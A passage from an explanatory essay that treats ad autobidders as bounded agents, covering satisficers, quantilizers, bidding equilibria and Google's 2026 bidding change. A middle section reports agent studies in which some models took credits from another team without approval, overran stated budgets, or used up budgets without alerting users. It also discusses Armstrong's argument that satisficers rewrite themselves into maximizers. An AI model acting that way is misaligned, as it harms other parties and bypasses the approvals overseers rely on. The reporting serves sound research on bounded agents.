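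Late conversions could account for much of this. Amsive published its figures on August 28, five days after the week ended, and its method note doesn't mention a correction for conversions that had yet to arrive. Conversions from the earlier weeks had more time to arrive. If 15% of the latest week's conversions were still missing, that alone would explain the whole fall in the conversion rate, in campaigns with and without enough budget. CPA rose about 30% in financial services, 5% in insurance and hardly at all in education, which is also consistent with other causes.

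The rollout was also incomplete during Amsive's week, so some campaigns may still have been on the old logic. Results from September don't isolate the new logic either, because they mix in the effects of other changes. According to PPC Land (2026), Google began moving some Search campaigns to AI Max, which can match ads to a wider range of searches, on September 1, and it planned to remove a language setting later that month.

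Vallaeys recommends comparing budget-limited campaigns with similar campaigns that have enough money. This removes seasonal changes that affect both groups, but the groups compete in the same auctions. If cheap clicks move from one group to the other, the difference between them overstates the first group's loss because it also includes the second group's gain. Google could measure the effect more reliably by leaving a random set of whole markets on the old logic for a few months and comparing their conversions, costs and budgets with the rest. Neither Google nor any outside group seems to have published such a test, or an analysis larger than the two agencies'.

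## Whether these bidders are satisficers or constrained maximizers

In the four-block example, an advertiser with a $120 budget and a $10 target got 20 conversions under Google's old bidding logic and may get 12 under the new one. Both results stay within both limits, so to tell what kind of agent is bidding, we have to look at what it does with any room the limits leave. AI researchers have proposed several kinds of limited agent, and given the same four blocks, each would buy something different.

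### Four kinds of limited agent

The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean settling for an option that is good enough. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes this as behavior organized around an aspiration level instead of an optimum. It also offers a useful test for satisficing, which is whether reaching that level changes what an agent does. If V(x) is the number of conversions a purchase x brings, a satisficer with aspiration level s accepts any x for which V(x) ≥ s. Suppose s is 20, and the satisficer could get at least 20 conversions by buying either A and B for $120 or C and D for $320. The rule doesn't determine which pair it buys.

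Simon's reason, as *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) summarizes it, was that real agents have limited information, computing power and time. An autobidder has the same problem, since its multiplier is a rough estimate that it keeps correcting through the day. But it is still attempting to maximize, even if only roughly.

Alignment researchers became interested in satisficers because an agent that has enough might leave the rest of the world alone. There are two common ways to define "enough" when outcomes are uncertain. An agent can accept any plan whose expected number of conversions is at least 20. Or it can maximize the expected value of min(V, 20), where V is the number of conversions, so that conversions beyond 20 add no value. A plan with a 1% chance of 2,000 conversions and a 99% chance of none has 20 expected conversions, so it meets the threshold,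 but it scores only 0.2 with the cap.

A constrained maximizer seeks as much as possible within fixed limits:

maximize V(x) subject to p(x) ≤ B and p(x) ≤ T·V(x),

This is the autobidding problem from earlier, with budget B and target CPA T. With a $10 target and plenty of budget, the constrained maximizer buys 36 conversions for $360.

A quantilizer picks at random from the better part of a set of ordinary actions. It needs a base distribution P, such as human managers' past bids, and a fraction q. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines it using a cutoff, the lowest score that actions drawn from P exceed with probability at most q. Under this definition, each action x above the cutoff gets probability P(x)/q, and actions exactly at the cutoff share the remaining probability.

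Suppose managers have bid $5, $9, $10, $13 or $21 per conversion on the four blocks, equally often. Each bid's score is the number of conversions it gets, or zero if the average cost is above $10, so the scores are 10, 20, 20, 30 and 0. With q at 0.4, the quantilizer bids $13 half the time and $9 and $10 a quarter of the time each, which gets 25 conversions on average. In return, it rarely makes an unusual bid. If one past bid in 1,000 was a typing error, the quantilizer repeats the error at most once in 400 bids, however high that bid scores.

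*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. It also asks where a trusted base distribution would come from. In advertising, the logs of past bids are an obvious candidate, and the Decision Transformer comes fairly close to a quantilizer when its operator requests a total that only the better past campaigns reached. But many learned bidders only start from the logs and are then trained to score as high as possible. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects that limiting how hard an agent optimizes would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile as a safeguard. In the example, the quantilizer gives up 11 of the 36 conversions.

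A controller holds a quantity at a set value, as a thermostat does. If the quantity is the average cost per conversion, the controller minimizes |p(x)/V(x) − T|. With T at $10, buying B and C (20 conversions for $200) is as good by this measure as buying 36 conversions for $360, because both average $10. An average of $8 is as bad as $12. An advertiser would usually be pleased with an $8 average, and a constrained maximizer would use the room below the target to buy more conversions.

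### What the textbook bidder does in each case

The table compares the constrained maximizer, the textbook autobidder, with a satisficer that needs 20 conversions at an average cost no higher than the target and takes the cheapest ones.

| Situation | Satisficer | Textbook autobidder |
|---|---|---|
| $10 target, ample budget | Stops at 20 | Reaches 30 at an average of $8, then buys six more at $20 each |
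| $10 target, all prices four times as high | Has no acceptable option | Buys nothing |
| $15 target, $500 budget | Stops at 20 | Buys all 40 for $440 and has $60 left |
| $10 target, $120 budget | Stops at 20 | Stops at 20 |

The top row shows that the textbook autobidder is a constrained maximizer, not a satisficer. A satisficer would have met its goal once the average cost was below the target. The autobidder keeps buying conversions however many it already has, because the target only limits how it may get more.

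When prices are too high, the textbook bidder buys nothing, because any purchase would exceed the target. Deployed bidders may behave differently. For example, the reward that JD.com uses in training gives 4 points for buying block A at $16 per conversion with a $10 target, and none for staying out. *LBM* (2026) reports that learned bidders occasionally raise their bids even when the cost per conversion is far above the limit. This behavior fits none of the four types and is probably an error.

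With the $15 target, the autobidder leaves $60 unspent because it has nothing left to buy, not because it is satisfied with what it has. If a fifth block appeared at $15 per conversion, it would spend the $60 on four more conversions. More generally, Aggarwal and colleagues say that one of a value maximizer's limits usually binds unless spending more would win it nothing.

In the bottom row, both agents buy the same 20 conversions, so an observer who saw only that campaign couldn't tell them apart. If the budget doubled, the satisficer would leave the extra money unspent, while the autobidder would buy block C. The autobidder stops at 20 only because it runs out of money, a limit that isn't part of its goal.

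A profit maximizer also stops with money left, and it isn't a satisficer either. Aggarwal and colleagues place it on one scale with the value maximizer. Every bidder on that scale maximizes the value won minus λ times the cost, with λ at 0 for the value maximizer and 1 for the profit maximizer. If conversions are worth $15 each and no limit is binding, the bidder in the example starts skipping block D once λ passes 0.75.

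An advertiser who wants only 20 conversions could write a script that pauses the campaign when the twentieth arrives. But conversions arrive late, so the script would overshoot by however many were still to come.

### Why a cost target sets no ceiling

A cost target limits the ratio of spending to conversions, so a bidder that doubles both leaves its compliance unchanged. In a market with a hundred copies of each block, the $10 target allows 3,600 conversions for $36,000.

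Growth in cheap opportunities has an even larger effect. Suppose a fifth block offers 1,000 conversions at $9 each. Buying it leaves $1,000 of new room under the target, far more than the bidder needs to buy the rest of block D. The bidder now buys 1,040 conversions for $9,440, an average of about $9.08 each. Its spending has grown 26-fold without any change by the advertiser.

Only the budget keeps spending from growing with the market. With a $500 budget, the bidder spends $500 however large the market becomes. Google nevertheless advises advertisers with cost targets to keep the daily budget "comfortably higher" than average daily spending, according to its help page on the August 2026 change. An advertiser who follows that advice still has a cap on spending, but the campaign rarely reaches it. For bounded AI agents, a limit on efficiency, such as harm per task or cost per result, likewise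 doesn't limit total resources or total effect, so a very efficient agent could grow without ever breaking the limit.

### Budget-limited campaigns after August 2026

The textbook model can't explain the drop from 20 conversions to 12. Vallaeys describes the August change as one in which the bidder follows the advertiser's instruction when budget and efficiency conflict. Google (2026) was more explicit, and came close to defining a controller, when it told developers in a June notice that campaigns with a target "will focus on achieving that stated target rather than maximizing volume".

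It can't be the whole definition, because a pure controller would have no reason to spend the budget. Five conversions for $50 also average $10. Google still tells advertisers that a larger budget will bring more conversions at the target, so volume must count for something. A small change to the textbook problem gives this pattern:

maximize V(x) subject to p(x) ≤ B and p(x) = T·V(x).

The bidder must now meet the cost target exactly, so each $120 of budget brings 12 conversions, up to the same maximum of 36 as before. On this reading, the bidder controls cost and maximizes volume.

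The bidder may still be an ordinary maximizer, as in the earlier illustration, where it ignores its budget when bidding but enters only some auctions. The two readings imply the same result at a $10 target but different results at $15. All four blocks together average only $11 per conversion, so a maximizer that enters a random share of the auctions would get about 11 conversions for $120. A controller that insisted on $15 would have to skip cheap conversions for expensive ones, and would get only 8. Campaigns with very loose targets could therefore show which reading is right. The agency smec found that the median budget-limited campaign settled at its target, which fits both readings.

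The new behavior has exceptions. Google's FAQ says that campaigns with one total budget for a fixed range of dates still use as much of that budget as the target allows. Maximize conversions remains a plain constrained maximizer.

Neither reading makes the bidder a satisficer. A satisficer with a limit of $10 on its average would accept $6, while the new bidder moves away from $6. A controller has no reason to push the quantity it controls to an extreme, which may make it seem safer than a maximizer, but this bidder's spending can still grow as far as the budget allows because the quantity it controls is a ratio.

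### Whether satisficers turn into maximizers

Some alignment researchers doubt that satisficers would stay satisficers. The best-known version of this argument is Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). Armstrong considers an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a certain level, and that can rewrite its own code. The argument has three steps:

1. For any goal U, the expected value of U is at least as high if a maximizer of U exists as if an otherwise equal satisficer does, because the satisficer will sometimes make a worse choice.
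2. A satisficer that has found a plan for reaching its level could therefore also reach it by becoming a maximizer and letting the maximizer carry out the plan.
3. If the plan is complicated and self-modification is simple, becoming a maximizer is the easier route.

Armstrong notes that the inequality can fail when other agents punish maximizers. A commenter adds that a satisficer might make modest demands to avoid opposition.

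Several people objected that a satisficer already above its level has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer is an acceptable action, while staying a satisficer might not be. His reply shows that the agent may rewrite itself, which is a weaker claim than the title makes. If several actions are good enough, the outcome depends on a tie-breaking rule that the definition leaves out. Armstrong returned to the subject in March 2015 with *Satisficers' undefined behaviour* and two posts on how to define and create a satisficer, according to GreaterWrong's *Satisficer* page.

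A commenter called BruceyB described a case where a satisficer's only acceptable choice is to rewrite itself as a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer who needs an expected 9 paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, then 10 if she refuses the 9. Sally knows she would accept the 9, so she expects 8.5, which is too low. As a maximizer she would hold out for 10 and expect 9, so she has to become one before the toss.

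The example works only if the agent chooses one step at a time. A satisficer that could commit to a whole strategy in advance would commit to refusing the 9 without rewriting itself, though it would then act like a maximizer in this game. The example also needs the threshold version of satisficing, because with utility capped at 9, both strategies are worth 8.5 and Sally has nothing to gain. Another commenter proposed a two-sided goal, such as making between 8 and 11 paperclips, which a paperclip maximizer would overshoot. Armstrong answered that agents with capped or two-sided utility already maximize a bounded function, and the two agreed that the rest of their dispute was about words. The distinction still matters in practice, because an agent with a two-sided goal loses something by overshooting.

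The objection that seems hardest to answer is that a satisficer might build a maximizing assistant to gather resources, and the assistant might keep gathering them after the satisficer had enough.

An autobidder meets almost none of the premises of Armstrong's argument. The textbook version isn't a satisficer. It can't rewrite its objective or build another agent, because its only action is to set a bid. It also has no model of how a different version of itself would perform. So the fact that autobidders haven't rewritten themselves in two decades isn't evidence against the argument.

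The advertiser fits the premise about helpers much better. Suppose a furniture workshop can fill 20 orders a day and wants no more. It sets a $10 cost target and a generous budget, and the autobidder brings it 36 orders. The workshop hired a maximizer because that was the product on sale. The harm is small because the workshop can lower the budget the next day. Advertisers and platforms can also do the rewriting that the autobidder can't, by loosening or removing its target.

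### Whether language-model agents keep to bounded goals

Some researchers now use language models as bidders, which can receive their limits as text. The prompt in *Strategy-Aware Parameter-Efficient Adaptation for LLM-based Auto-Bidding* (2026) tells the model to maximize conversions "while strictly adhering to the budget and CPA constraints". Several groups have tested how well language models obey such instructions in other tasks.

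*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could keep a number near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. Each model had 10 runs of 100 steps. With one number, both models largely succeeded. With two independent numbers, they often did well for many steps and then let one grow out of control. In the worst run shown, GPT-4o mini raised its additions by about five units at a time and finished 10,978 above a target of 100, although the penalties by then were hundreds of times larger than the reward for adding more. *BioBlue* doesn't report how often this happened, and both models are now old. The result still suggests that a model can follow a bounded goal at first and stop following it later, which a short test would miss.

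Stating a budget in a prompt may have little effect on its own. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents small programs to repair. They varied whether the prompt stated a limit of 1,532 tokens (units of text a model reads and writes) and whether software enforced it. Each condition in the main test had 544 runs.

| Condition | Average tokens used | Programs repaired |
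|---|---|---|
| No budget | 10,088 | 73.5% |
| Budget stated, not enforced | 9,281 | 76.5% |
| Budget enforced, not stated | 630 | 53.5% |
| Budget stated and enforced | 609 | 57.9% |

Agents that were only told about the token budget used six times as much as it allowed, which may be partly because they had no running count of their tokens. Enforcing the budget kept agents within it whether or not they knew about it, but they repaired fewer programs. With the budget enforced, giving agents an irrelevant sentence as long as the budget statement brought the repair rate to 60.7%, so the higher rate among agents told about the budget may not come from knowing about it.

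Giving an agent a running count of its budget isn't enough to keep it within the limit either. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) told agents their total and remaining budget at every turn. Before further training, a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its attempts. Training that penalized overspending helped a great deal, though no method achieved perfect compliance everywhere. The strictest penalty, which scored any overspending as worse than failing the task, generally gave the best compliance but led to fewer successes within budget. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues warn that if training limits only the average, an agent can break tight budgets and make up for it on generous ones. An autobidder can buy $20 conversions under a $10 target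 for the same reason.

Other agents treat a budget as an amount to use up. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents allowed eight actions kept querying a failing source until the eighth. When allowed sixteen, they continued until the sixteenth, making roughly twice as many queries with no more success. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that five frontier agents kept using their budgets on tasks they were unlikely to finish instead of alerting the user.

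*EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) charges agents 18 units for a keyword search and 260 for a deep research tool. On 72 questions that a cheap search could answer, agents based on Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded their budgets 74% and 99% of the time. GPT-5.4 spent too little. On questions that needed the deep research tool, raising its budget enough to cover the tool increased its use only from 0% to 3%. A constrained maximizer would have responded to the larger budget, so GPT-5.4 wasn't behaving like one here.

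Agents also stop too early. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to collect a fixed number of valid items. They completed many of the 50-item tasks but only three of the nine 100-item tasks in each condition. Stopping short of the requested number isn't satisficing, because the agent never reached the level that counts as good enough.

These failures mostly look like poor bookkeeping or poor judgment. Agents that enlarged their own limits would be more worrying, and closer to what Armstrong had in mind. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested for this with ten models and 1,680 runs. In one of the seven tasks, a cloud service is about to exceed its budget. The agent can scale down the service and request more money, or it can take credits from another team without the required approval.

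Across all tasks, agents took such shortcuts in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. When the researchers blocked the honest route, the number of runs with shortcuts rose from 4 to 37 out of 210. Telling agents that success was critical made no difference. In the cloud task with the honest route blocked, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

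*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) found much higher rates. The 12 models it tested broke ethical, legal or safety constraints in 0% to 62.8% of cases, and most did so in at least a quarter. But these rates aren't comparable with the 5.1%, because the scenarios put agents under strong pressure to hit a performance figure, and some included a direct order to reach it.

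In a small follow-up to *Instrumental Choices*, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the honest route was blocked. A reminder of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, and so did an approved way to report that they were stuck. Most of the remaining cases came from the cloud task, where the tool for moving another team's credits still worked.

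## What happens when many constrained bidders compete

So far the four blocks have had fixed prices. In a second-price auction, though, the price of a block is the highest rival bid, and most rivals use autobidders too. Suppose the rivals raise their cost targets by a quarter and their autobidders raise every bid in proportion. The blocks now cost $50, $100, $150 and $250. An advertiser with a $10 target now buys blocks A, B and C for $300 and gets 30 conversions, down from 36. Its settings haven't changed and its average cost is still $10, but it has lost a sixth of its volume.

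That calculation is incomplete because the rivals' costs also depend on this advertiser's bids. A full answer needs a set of bids at which all the autobidders stop adjusting.

### Equilibrium between two autobidders

In an autobidding equilibrium, no autobidder can win more without breaking its limits. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition for second-price auctions in which every bidder has a return target and a single multiplier. Every bidder meets its target, and its return can exceed the target only if its multiplier has reached a preset ceiling. Tied bidders may split an auction, which guarantees that at least one equilibrium exists. Some markets would have none without splitting.

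There can also be several. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Put into dollars, it has two shops, each with a $10 target and no budget limit, competing for two blocks of searches.

| Block | Conversions if shop 1 wins | Conversions if shop 2 wins |
|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 10 |
| Y | 10 | 20 |

Suppose both shops bid $20 per expected conversion. Shop 1 bids $400 for block X and shop 2 bids $200, so shop 1 wins and pays $200, or $10 per conversion. Shop 2 wins block Y on the same terms. Either shop would have to pay another $400 to win the other block as well, raising its average cost to $20 per conversion. Neither can improve, and the 40 conversions are the most the two shops could get together.

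Now suppose shop 1 bids $25 per expected conversion and shop 2 bids $10. Shop 1 wins X for $100 and Y for $200, which makes 30 conversions at $10 each. Shop 2 could take Y back only by paying $250, or $12.50 per conversion, so it wins nothing. This is also an equilibrium, and so is the reverse, in which shop 2 wins both.

The outcome depends on the shops' starting bids. Paes Leme and colleagues assume that each autobidder raises its bid while it has room under its target and lowers it while it is over. If both shops start at $20, neither changes its bid and the even split holds. Any small disturbance destroys this equilibrium. If shop 1 starts at $21, for example, shop 2 pays $210 for Y and is over its target, so it lowers its bid. That makes X cheaper for shop 1, which raises its bid, and the process continues until shop 1 has both blocks.

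Loosening a target is one such disturbance. If shop 1 raises its target to $12 while the shops are evenly split, the same process ends with shop 1 buying both blocks for $360, or $12 per conversion. Shop 2, which still has its $10 target, goes from 20 conversions to none.

### Liquid welfare and the platform's revenue

Economists usually judge an auction by whether the goods go to the bidders who value them most. Autobidders report limits instead of values, so researchers use liquid welfare, which is the most that the advertisers' limits would allow them to pay for what they won. If advertiser i has budget B_i and target T_i and wins V_i conversions, liquid welfare is

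Σ min(B_i, T_i V_i).

In the even split, each shop wins 20 conversions with a $10 target, so liquid welfare is $400. The platform's revenue can't exceed liquid welfare, because no advertiser may pay more than its limits allow. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that the two are equal if every bidder's budget or target binds. Revenue in the even split is also $400. If both shops raised their targets to $12 and the split held, revenue would be $480 for the same 40 conversions.

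When a limit is slack, the platform collects less. An advertiser with a $15 target and an ample budget buys all four of the original blocks for $440, although its target would allow $600.

Loosening a target doesn't always raise the platform's revenue. When only shop 1 raises its target to $12, revenue falls from $400 to $360, because shop 1 takes over searches that convert better for shop 2. The platform gains from looser targets when advertisers keep winning roughly the same ads.

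The word "welfare" can be misleading here, because liquid welfare is calculated from advertisers' stated limits, whether or not those limits are sensible. If the shops raise their targets from $10 to $12 and split the blocks as before, liquid welfare rises by $80, but no customer gets a more useful ad and both shops earn less.

### How much competition can waste

In the two-shop example, the worst equilibrium has a liquid welfare of $300, while the best possible allocation has $400. The price of anarchy is the largest ratio of the best liquid welfare to that of the worst equilibrium across all possible markets. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta proved in 2019 that it is 2 for second-price auctions, so an equilibrium can lose up to half of the best possible liquid welfare.

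An example adapted from *Efficiency of non-truthful auctions under auto-bidding* (Liaw, Mehta and Perlroth, 2022) comes close to that limit. Both advertisers again have a $10 target.

| Block | Conversions if shop 1 wins | Conversions if shop 2 wins |
|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 0 |
| Y | 1 | 99 |

Nobody else wants X, so shop 1 gets it for free and has $1,000 of room under its target. Shop 2 bids $990 for Y, the most its target allows. Shop 1 outbids it and pays $990 for a single conversion, but stays within its target because its average is only about $9.80. Together the two shops get 101 conversions, when they could have had 199. This is a more extreme version of the $20 conversion from block D, and here a rival bears most of the loss.

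*Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026) extends the result to shopping ads, with a proof that takes two steps:

1. Liquid welfare is at least as high as revenue, since every bidder keeps to its target.
2. When the wrong bidder wins an auction, it pays at least what the right bidder bid, and the right bidder bid at least what the ad was worth at its target. The welfare lost in that auction is therefore no more than the price paid. Summed over all auctions, achieved welfare plus revenue is at least the best possible welfare.

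Together, these mean that the achieved welfare is at least half of the best possible welfare. In the example, $1,010 of welfare plus $990 of revenue is $2,000, just above the best possible welfare of $1,990.

First-price auctions have the same worst case if autobidders may bid differently in different auctions, because shop 1 can bid a cent for X and just over $990 for Y. The waste disappears if each autobidder must use a single multiplier in every auction. Shop 1 then bids $10 per conversion everywhere and pays $1,000 for X, which leaves it no slack to bid above that rate on Y.

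A platform that can predict conversions has other remedies. In 2021, Deng and colleagues proposed adding to each bid a boost proportional to the bidder's value for the ad. If the boost equals that value, equilibria reach at least two thirds of the best possible welfare. In the example, shop 1 would have to pay $1,970 for Y, which it can't afford. Reserve prices work in a similar way. *Smoothness Meets Autobidding* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues, 2025) reports that if every reserve in a first-price auction is at least 80% of the most the platform could charge, value maximizers reach at least 83% of the best possible welfare. An $800 reserve on X would leave shop 1 too little room to buy Y.

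Without such information, the platform can do little. Liaw and colleagues found a first-price auction that chooses the winner partly at random and guarantees 56% with two bidders. They also proved that as the number of bidders grows, no auction in a very broad class can guarantee more than half. A platform also can't count on steering its autobidders to a good equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a market has an equilibrium even slightly better than the worst-case half, so no known method can decide this quickly in every case.

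Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues show that when profit maximizers compete with value maximizers in first-price auctions, the guarantee falls slightly, from 50% to about 46%. These figures are all worst cases, built from extreme markets like the one above, so they don't measure how much welfare a typical ad market loses. Calculating that loss would require knowing what every ad was worth to every bidder.

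### Bids that may never settle

Two autobidders that follow the adjustment rule settle down if each auction is a tiny part of the market and bids don't grow without limit. Paes Leme and colleagues found that three may not. In their example, each of three shops has one block that it converts well and another that it converts half as well. The blocks are arranged so that shop 1's bid sets the price for shop 2, shop 2's sets the price for shop 3, and shop 3's sets the price for shop 1.

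Say shop 1 raises its bid. Shop 2's costs go up, so it bids less. That lowers shop 3's costs, so shop 3 bids more. Shop 1's costs then rise and it has to cut its bid, which sets off the same chain in reverse. In simulations with values drawn at random around these averages, the bids keep cycling. In rings with an even number of bidders, the bids instead settle into a pattern that alternates between high and low around the ring.

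*Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* proves that groups of such bidders can behave like Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known for chaos. Tiny differences in starting bids then grow exponentially, so nobody can predict bids far ahead. If the bidders adjust in large steps, even two bidders competing for two items can become chaotic, much like the overcorrecting budget bidder described earlier.

Whether bids settle can depend on the auction format. Under pure first pricing with a single multiplier, Paes Leme and colleagues prove that every bidder's multiplier moves to 1, so that each bids exactly its target. They also simulated one market in which the price was a weighted average of the winner's bid and the second-highest bid. Bids stopped cycling once the weight on the second-highest bid fell below about 85%. For bidders with budgets instead of cost targets, *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding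 Platforms* (Caragiannis, Ipsen and Skoulakis, 2026) shows that the first-price equilibrium, which is unique, earns at least half of what the platform could collect by charging each advertiser a different price for the same ad.

Bids can cycle while every advertiser stays within its limits. Under the rule that Paes Leme and colleagues study, a bid rises by exactly the amount left under the limit and falls by exactly the amount overspent. If the bid stays within some range, these rises and falls nearly cancel out, and the average miss shrinks in proportion to the length of the run. Each advertiser's average cost can therefore stay close to its target even if the bids are unpredictable. This assumes that the bidder predicts conversions perfectly, which real bidders don't.

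The welfare guarantee also holds without an equilibrium. *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (2022) shows that if every bidder paces its budget with a simple feedback rule, expected liquid welfare is at least half of the best possible, minus a term for what the bidders lose while learning. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, later work gives a similar guarantee for value maximizers with both a budget and a return target.

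These results matter because real ad markets may seldom reach an equilibrium. One can be very hard to find. Hansen, Li and Nie (2026) prove in *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* that computing even a rough approximation of an equilibrium in a single shopping-ad auction is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game. The market also keeps changing, since advertisers often adjust their budgets and targets during the day. It is unclear whether live bids cycle, because the examples come from proofs and simulations in which only the bids change.

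### Whether a false target or budget pays

If an advertiser's limits affect its rivals' bids, it might gain by stating limits that aren't its real ones. Alimohammadi and colleagues give an example with four searches, sold by second-price auction, that are worth these amounts to two advertisers:

| | Search 1 | Search 2 | Search 3 | Search 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser 1 | $2.10 | $40 | $30 | $20 |
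| Advertiser 2 | $1 | $20 | $25 | $100 |

Advertiser 1 has a budget of $20 and advertiser 2 has $49. In one equilibrium, advertiser 1 pays $19.11 for the first two searches, together worth $42.10. If it claims to have only $10, there is an equilibrium in which it pays $10 for the first three, together worth $72.10. Advertiser 2 would need $50 to win both of the last two searches against advertiser 1's new, higher bids, but it has only $49.

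However, the same bids would be an equilibrium with the true budget of $20, so the false report helps only if it changes which equilibrium the autobidders reach. Alimohammadi and colleagues say no other division of the searches is stable at $10, but their equilibrium conditions also allow one in which advertiser 1 wins only the first search. In that equilibrium, advertiser 1 bids 0.54 times its value for each search and its rival bids 1.1 times its own.

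In *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, Liaw and Zhu (2025) object that this approach compares the worst result of honesty with the best result of lying. They instead compare worst with worst and best with best for advertisers with cost targets in second-price auctions. On either comparison, stating a target below the true one never helps. In the earlier two-shop example, shop 1's best equilibrium brings 30 conversions if it states its true $10 target and 20 if it states $8. Its worst equilibrium brings none in either case. The proof covers any number of advertisers if their autobidders can bid differently in each auction, but only two advertisers if each autobidder has a single multiplier.

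The platform can also design the auction so that no advertiser gains by misstating its budget or target. In *Mechanism Design via Market Clearing-Prices for Value Maximizers*, Liu, Shen and Wang (2026) have the platform compute prices at which demand equals supply, given everyone's stated budgets and targets. The platform earns at least half of the maximum revenue. The result is equivalent to a first-price auction with one multiplier per bidder. The design relies on the platform predicting accurately what each ad is worth, and an advertiser might still gain by splitting its campaign into several, as described earlier.

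To gain from reporting a false limit, an advertiser would need to know its rivals' values and budgets and guess which equilibrium would follow. Alimohammadi and colleagues also find that advertisers have less reason to misreport when competition for every search is intense. Strategic misreporting therefore seems a smaller threat to stated limits than ordinary pressure to loosen them.

### Whether competition eliminates limited bidders

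The argument that competition eliminates limited agents has three premises when applied to ads: bidders with looser limits win more auctions, winning more gives them a lasting advantage, and bidders with tighter limits then disappear.

In the two-shop example, shop 1 took everything by raising its target by $2, which supports the first premise. But a looser target helps only if the budget allows it. After Google's August 2026 change, budget-limited campaigns paid more per click, so they got fewer clicks for the same money.

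A better product or website can also outweigh a looser target. An advertiser that bids $10 per conversion and converts 4% of its clicks can bid 40 cents per click. A rival that bids $15 per conversion but converts only 2% bids 30 cents and loses.

Whether winning more conversions gives a shop a lasting advantage depends on what the extra ones cost. Suppose each conversion is worth $15 to either shop. The shops start from the even split, then shop 1 changes its target while shop 2 keeps its target of $10. The table shows where the bids settle.

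| Shop 1's target | Shop 1's conversions | Shop 1's profit | Shop 2's conversions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 (even split) | 20 | $100 | 20 |
| $11 | 30 | $120 | 0 |
| $12 | 30 | $90 | 0 |
| $14 | 30 | $30 | 0 |

Modest loosening raises shop 1's profit, but beyond about $11.67 it wins every auction and earns less than when it shared them. An autobidder buys ads for a firm, which funds its budget and has to cover its own costs. In the four-block example, the advertiser earned less by buying all 40 conversions than by stopping at 30. If firms pay for their growth out of profit, the firm that buys fewer ads will grow faster.

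This reply has limits. A firm with patient investors can overpay for years. A returning customer may also be worth far more than the first sale, in which case the tighter target was a mistake and puts the firm at a disadvantage against its competitors. If a conversion is really worth $25, buying all four blocks earns $560, while stopping at 30 conversions earns $510.

The outcome in the two-shop market can also depend on the shops' past targets. Suppose shop 1 raises its target to $12, takes both blocks, and then goes back to $10. The bids settle where shop 1 has all 30 conversions at $10 each, for a profit of $150, rather than returning to the even split. After briefly overpaying, shop 1 keeps this advantage at least until shop 2 raises its own target far enough to reverse it. Whether this happens in real markets is unknown, and a market with many bidders and constantly changing demand may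 be much less sensitive to one advertiser's history.

Whether a rival can push a limited bidder out entirely depends on the type of limit. In the model by Feng and colleagues in which two advertisers split identical ads in proportion to their budgets, neither can win every ad with a finite budget. A bidder with a cost target can lose every ad, because it stops buying once the price is too high. Shop 2 loses its conversions but keeps the $200 it would have paid for them, which it can spend on another platform or save until prices fall.

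There is little evidence on whether limited bidders disappear. If competition quickly eliminated bidders with cost targets, they should be rare among the largest campaigns by now, but over half of the largest campaigns in Adalysis's sample used Target CPA. However, the sample covers campaigns at a single point in time and doesn't track firms, so it can't show whether advertisers with tight targets shrank or closed more often than others.

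Nobody seems to have published data linking each advertiser's limits to its later profits and survival, which would settle this. Ad prices are a poor substitute because they can rise for more than one reason. Looser bidders could be driving them up, but a federal court found that Google itself had raised the prices of text ads by changing its auctions.

Competition could also weaken limits without eliminating anyone. After shop 1 raises its target to $11, shop 2 has no conversions and a strong reason to raise its own. Suppose the two keep matching each other and return to the even split each time:

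| Both shops' target | Conversions per shop | Profit per shop | Platform's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 20 | $100 | $400 |
| $12 | 20 | $60 | $480 |
| $14 | 20 | $20 | $560 |
| $15 | 20 | $0 | $600 |

Neither shop gains customers, and the platform collects all the profit they give up. The process should stop near $15, because above that each sale loses money. Both shops have a binding cost target the whole time, so counting such targets in a survey would show no change.

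## Defaults and settings that remove or relax the cost target

A cost target limits an autobidder only if the advertiser enters one. In the four-block example, an advertiser with a $440 budget and a $10 target gets 36 conversions for $360. If the same advertiser leaves the target blank, the autobidder spends all $440 on 40 conversions, and the last four cost $20 each. Competition gives advertisers reasons to loosen their targets, but the platform decides whether a new campaign starts with a target and offers settings that relax it later.

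### How Google arranged the choice

Google has offered cost targets since 2007 but volume maximization only since 2017. By early 2021, before Google rearranged its conversion-based strategies, advertisers on Google Search could choose among four: Target CPA, Target ROAS, Maximize conversions and Maximize conversion value.

| Date | Change for Search campaigns |
|---|---|
| April 20, 2021 | Google announces that both targets will become optional fields inside the Maximize strategies |
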